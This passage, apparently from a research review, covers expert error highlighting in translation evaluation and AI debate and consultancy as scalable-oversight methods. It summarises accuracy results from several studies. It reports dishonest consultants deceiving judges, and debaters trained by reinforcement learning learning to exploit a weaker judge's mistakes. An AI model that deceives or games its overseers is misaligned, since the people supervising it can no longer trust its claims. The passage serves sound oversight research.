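GEMBA marked no errors in 24% of the segments, and annotators added none in 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that GEMBA misses few errors, and propose skipping such segments to save money. But the annotators may have overlooked the same errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators correct error marks from GEMBA and a second model on news translations. The translators added roughly two marks for every one the models had made, which suggests that the models miss many errors by a stricter standard.

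Unlike Zouhar and colleagues, Riley and colleagues planted false highlights. They chose one document for each of two language pairs and marked one or two words per segment as a major error where none of three earlier annotators had seen a problem. They mixed these with real marks, and the translators corrected the whole set without knowing where any of the marks came from.

| Language pair | False highlights kept unchanged | Edited but not removed | Removed |
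|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 12.8% | 4.9% | 82.3% |
| English–German | 24.8% | 4.4% | 70.8% |

A few translators account for much of the failure to remove false highlights. The median translator kept 8.8% of them in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, while one kept 78.8%. If translators keep a quarter of the false highlights, at 5 points per major error, each false highlight adds an average penalty of about 1.2 points, more than a real minor error does. These translators corrected marks rather than choosing a score, so the effect of a false highlight on a person's own score is still unknown.

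### Expert highlights as the oracle

An oracle condition would give the scorer expert-marked spans instead of the model's. This can be circular when the scorer is a formula. If the trusted label is an expert's MQM score, that expert's spans reproduce it perfectly. Spans from a second expert are a better test. In Riley and colleagues' data, two experts' MQM scores agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another in only 53 to 58% of comparisons.

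When people are the scorers, the experiment needs to have them score the same translations with no highlights, with a model's highlights and with an expert's. The expert's highlights should not show how severe each error is, because people could then copy the expert's verdict instead of judging the errors themselves. Neither Zouhar and colleagues nor Riley and colleagues ran this experiment, so their results can't show how much better people would score with ideal highlights.

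Riley and colleagues came closest. They had translators start with no marks, a model's marks or another expert's marks, and scored each final set with the MQM formula. The table compares the results with those of a different translator who had rechecked their own work. Span agreement is character-level F1, and ranking agreement is the share of comparisons with the same result.

| Starting marks | Chinese–English, spans | Chinese–English, ranking | English–German, spans | English–German, ranking |
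|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.337 | 0.528 | 0.384 | 0.598 |
| a model's | 0.337 | 0.530 | 0.401 | 0.632 |
| another expert's | 0.348 | 0.553 | 0.412 | 0.641 |

For ranking, the model's marks gave about four fifths of the benefit of an expert's marks in English–German but almost none in Chinese–English. Differences this small could be due to chance. In another comparison from the same study, where a different translator worked from the model's marks, Chinese–English ranking agreement rose from 0.530 to 0.552. A second professional also corrected the expert's marks before the formula produced a score, an advantage that an ideal artifact shouldn't need.

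## Debate transcripts as the artifact

In a debate experiment, two models or people who know more than the judge argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge chooses an answer after reading their arguments. The debaters are the generator, the transcript is the artifact and the judge is the scorer. In most of these experiments, the judge can't check the transcript against the full text, whereas a person who scores a translation from highlights can read the whole text and overrule the highlights.

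*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In theory, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where a short proof is enough to check an answer. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so experiments are needed to test how well debate works in practice.

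Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents took turns choosing which ones to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not change the pixels, so the gain came entirely from choosing better pixels to reveal.

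### Consultancy and verified quotes

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Consultancy represents a worst case of training models on human ratings, where the raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true.

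Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is assigned its answer at random, unlike a real adviser. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested a version in which the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, argued for the answer it chose as correct. Its choice was right on 88% of reading questions, so a judge who always accepted it without checking would also score 88%, but would catch none of the consultant's mistakes.

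If the judge can't read the source text, debaters could invent evidence. To prevent this, most of these experiments mark a quote as verified if it matches the source word for word. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instructed judges to trust only verified quotes. Accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotes, because lying became easier.

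Verifying a quote proves that its words are in the source, but not that they are representative of it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate in which both debaters' quotes are genuine but at least one is misleading. The debaters disagree about why a family in a science fiction story is travelling through space. One says the family are missionaries and quotes a character who talks about building a community and having many children. The other says they want to make money and quotes the grandfather, who boasts about his hundred million dollars.

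One remedy is for the judge to choose what to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If one of its 20 requirements fails, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict 5% of the time, and 20 independent random checks find it 64% of the time, regardless of what the model writes. This works for a schedule because its requirements are separate and easy to check, but a question about a character's motives is harder to divide into such checks.

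### Performance gap recovered

Studies with a hidden text have three main reference points: the judge's accuracy without any help, with the transcript, and with the whole text. Khan and colleagues combine them into a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with transcript} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{accuracy with whole text} - \text{accuracy without help}}$$

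The LLM judge scored 48% without help, 75.6% with a debate and 92.5% with the whole text. Debate recovered $27.6/44.5$, or 62%, of the gap between the judge's scores without help and with the whole text. With consultancy, the judge scored 54%, recovering only 13% of the gap. On a larger set of 400 questions, the reported performance gap recovered (PGR) for debate was about 60%.

The share of the gap that debate recovers depends heavily on how well judges would score if they read the whole text. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without help and 88% with a debate, but none of them read the whole text. The closest available figure, from an earlier study, is 89%. Khan and colleagues expect this to be too low because they kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if careful readers would score 89%, but only 70% if they would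 score 100%.

PGR can also be high when the benefit is small. If a judge scores 85% without help, 89% with a debate and 90% with the whole text, the PGR is 80%, but the debate added only four points. A one-point error in the 89% figure would change the PGR by 20 points.

### Why full access is not the ceiling for a transcript

Khan and colleagues' judge scored 75.6% without the text and 92.5% with it. This 16.9-point difference is the effect of hiding the text, not an artifact gap. To measure an oracle-artifact ceiling, the same judge would need the best possible transcript, still without the text.

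The best possible transcript is hard to define. An expert who knows the answer could write one in which the wrong side argues badly, and almost any judge would then choose correctly because the transcript effectively gives away the answer. A fair version would have both sides argue as well as possible within the usual word limit. None of the experiments below includes this condition, but three results come close.

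Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 debaters with people, most of them competitive debaters, and kept human judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human debaters were also imperfect, and in 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

Khan and colleagues' error analysis allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy could improve with better transcripts. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those the honest side had chosen its quotes badly. If better quotes had corrected all of these errors, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 96%. This estimate is probably too high, because many errors also had other causes, such as the judge overlooking key evidence. An ideal dishonest side would also have argued better.

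LLM judges did better when Khan and colleagues removed the arguments from the debate transcripts and left only the quotes. The ordinary transcript was therefore not the best artifact for these judges, even with the same debaters. They kept the arguments because people find that format more natural.

### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments had discouraging results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short snippets from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers, who could view the story for 90 seconds, chose between two answers. They saw the story alone, with snippets from both sides, or with both snippets and arguments.

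Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and snippets. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues point out that the writers worked independently, so neither side could answer the other. But a second study with two turns, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, also did not raise accuracy significantly.

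Michael and colleagues then hid the story completely from the judge and let the debates run longer. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, and the judge decided when to stop. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters, and a preference model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Their debates had three rounds and a limit of 900 words. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

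| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

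Michael and colleagues based their estimate for the whole-text condition on debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were right, not on judges who read the stories. Their comparison of human debate with human consultancy is also less controlled than it looks, because they added consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over time. Khan and colleagues' main human test used only 47 questions, though debate also beat consultancy in each of their earlier trials that compared the two.

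These results contradict those of Parrish and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for a judge who already has snippets from both sides. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the judge gets evidence from only one side. Khan and colleagues compared debate with both consultancy and giving the judge no evidence. Quotes from both sides could produce most of the benefit in all three studies, even if the arguments around them add little. The LLM judges did better with quotes alone, which also supports this explanation.

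In human consultancies, where nobody argues the other side, dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent who has read the text can quote that evidence without being asked. Debates also needed less evidence, revealing 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

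### How much comes from refutation

Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of letting the debaters respond to each other. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to argue about stories, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo judged 433 questions without seeing the stories.

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| single consultancy | one side | 68% |
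| ensembled consultancy | each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| double consultancy | both sides together, written independently | 75% |
| debate | both sides, written in response to each other | 77% |

Ensembling corrects a judge that is too easily convinced. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in answer A after reading the case for A, and 60% confident in B after reading the case for B. In single consultancy, it accepts whichever answer is argued for, so it is right half the time. Averaging its confidence across the two cases gives A 60% and B 40%, so it chooses A.

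Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate didn't require the two sides to respond to each other. The last two may not come from refutation either, because Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters against an opponent and the consultants without one. Debates with one turn, where nobody could respond, were as useful to the judge as debates with two. Extra rounds also didn't help LLM judges in the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues.

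Refutation may matter more to human judges or in harder disputes. In Khan and colleagues' study, the honest debater had not responded adequately to its opponent in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, or about 3% of all debates. Better refutation could therefore have prevented some of the errors, but not most.

### When nothing is hidden

If most of debate's benefit comes from quoting a text the judge can't see, debate should help less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see an article. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was always the debater, and the judges varied in strength. The table, which omits the image task, compares debate with the same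 judge answering without help or an article.

| Judge | Hidden article | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest one. But every judge did best when it could read the article, so evaluators who can show the judge the source should do that first.

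When no information was hidden from the judge, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and the evidence for that is weak, with a p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so their arguments could add little to what it knew, and a persuasive wrong argument could still mislead it. On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

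Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, and found that the judge's logical errors caused 11 of the failures. The losing side had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, so even an ideal debater might not have convinced this judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found clearer benefits with a different kind of debate. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so neither condition forces a model to argue for something it believes is false.

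The table gives the gain in macro-F1, in points, from adding a critic. For correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge checked the solution itself instead of just summarising what the other models had said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
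| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, but the gains for the first three pairs were all statistically significant. In these pairs, the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge alone. In the last two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to summarise. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from general differences in ability.

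Critics helped mostly by exposing wrong solutions. On a programming problem, for example, a critic can name an input that makes the code fail. The judge can check that input directly, so it is more reliable evidence than a quote that may be out of context. One critique was enough, since removing all later arguments changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the first three pairs. For the larger Qwen pair, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap with debate, so debate's gain there did not come simply from extra computation.

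When a critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own. Someone who trusted the critic could therefore use its verdict directly. The judge is useful when the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments didn't test that case because the critic always gave its own opinion.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

A judge's prior beliefs affect how much a debate can help. Michael et al. and Khan et al. limited this effect by using fictional stories that most judges had never read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester et al. (2026) instead chose subjects people often have false beliefs about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Judges chose between a true and a false claim, read three rounds of debate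 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| people | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

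In this table, the changes are statistically significant only for GPT-5.2, Gemma 3 and people who read debates. The percentages for human debate are based on 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

The human result is encouraging, but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The group started below 50%, so people would also have improved by abandoning their first answers and guessing. The final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the range includes 50%. It is also not significantly higher than the 48.8% after consultancy. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read debates but before they held a group discussion, though this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

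Most of the AI judges, by contrast, could answer more than 80% of the questions correctly before seeing a debate, so a debate had more chances to make their answers worse than to improve them. Suppose a reader using only the transcript can choose the true claim 70% of the time. A person who starts at 41% accuracy would do better by relying on it, but a model that starts at 85% would do worse if it relied on the transcript alone. The difference between people and models described in the paper's title may therefore come partly from their starting accuracy, and not only from how well they judge arguments.

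To give people and models a more similar starting point, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. This brought the models' initial accuracy close to 50%, which left them more room to improve. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. These results are hard to compare with the human ones, though, because a model that keeps a false belief may be following its instructions.

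### Better debaters

Debater skill explains another conflict in the results. Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debates between GPT-4 models, while Khan and colleagues found a large benefit with GPT-4-Turbo. The GPT-4 debaters were poor at finding evidence. They quoted about 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes. In Khan and colleagues' tests, stronger debaters used more verified quotes.

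In Khan and colleagues' study, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human skill had a similar effect in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four points, even though the training never used the correct answers. Similar training for consultants had no clear effect on accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters, mostly on tasks where the judge could not see the article.

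All these studies may overestimate how well the method works if their models are bad at deception. Developers train models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants were much harder to catch.

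Training could remove this weakness. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study that used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematical reasoning, with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
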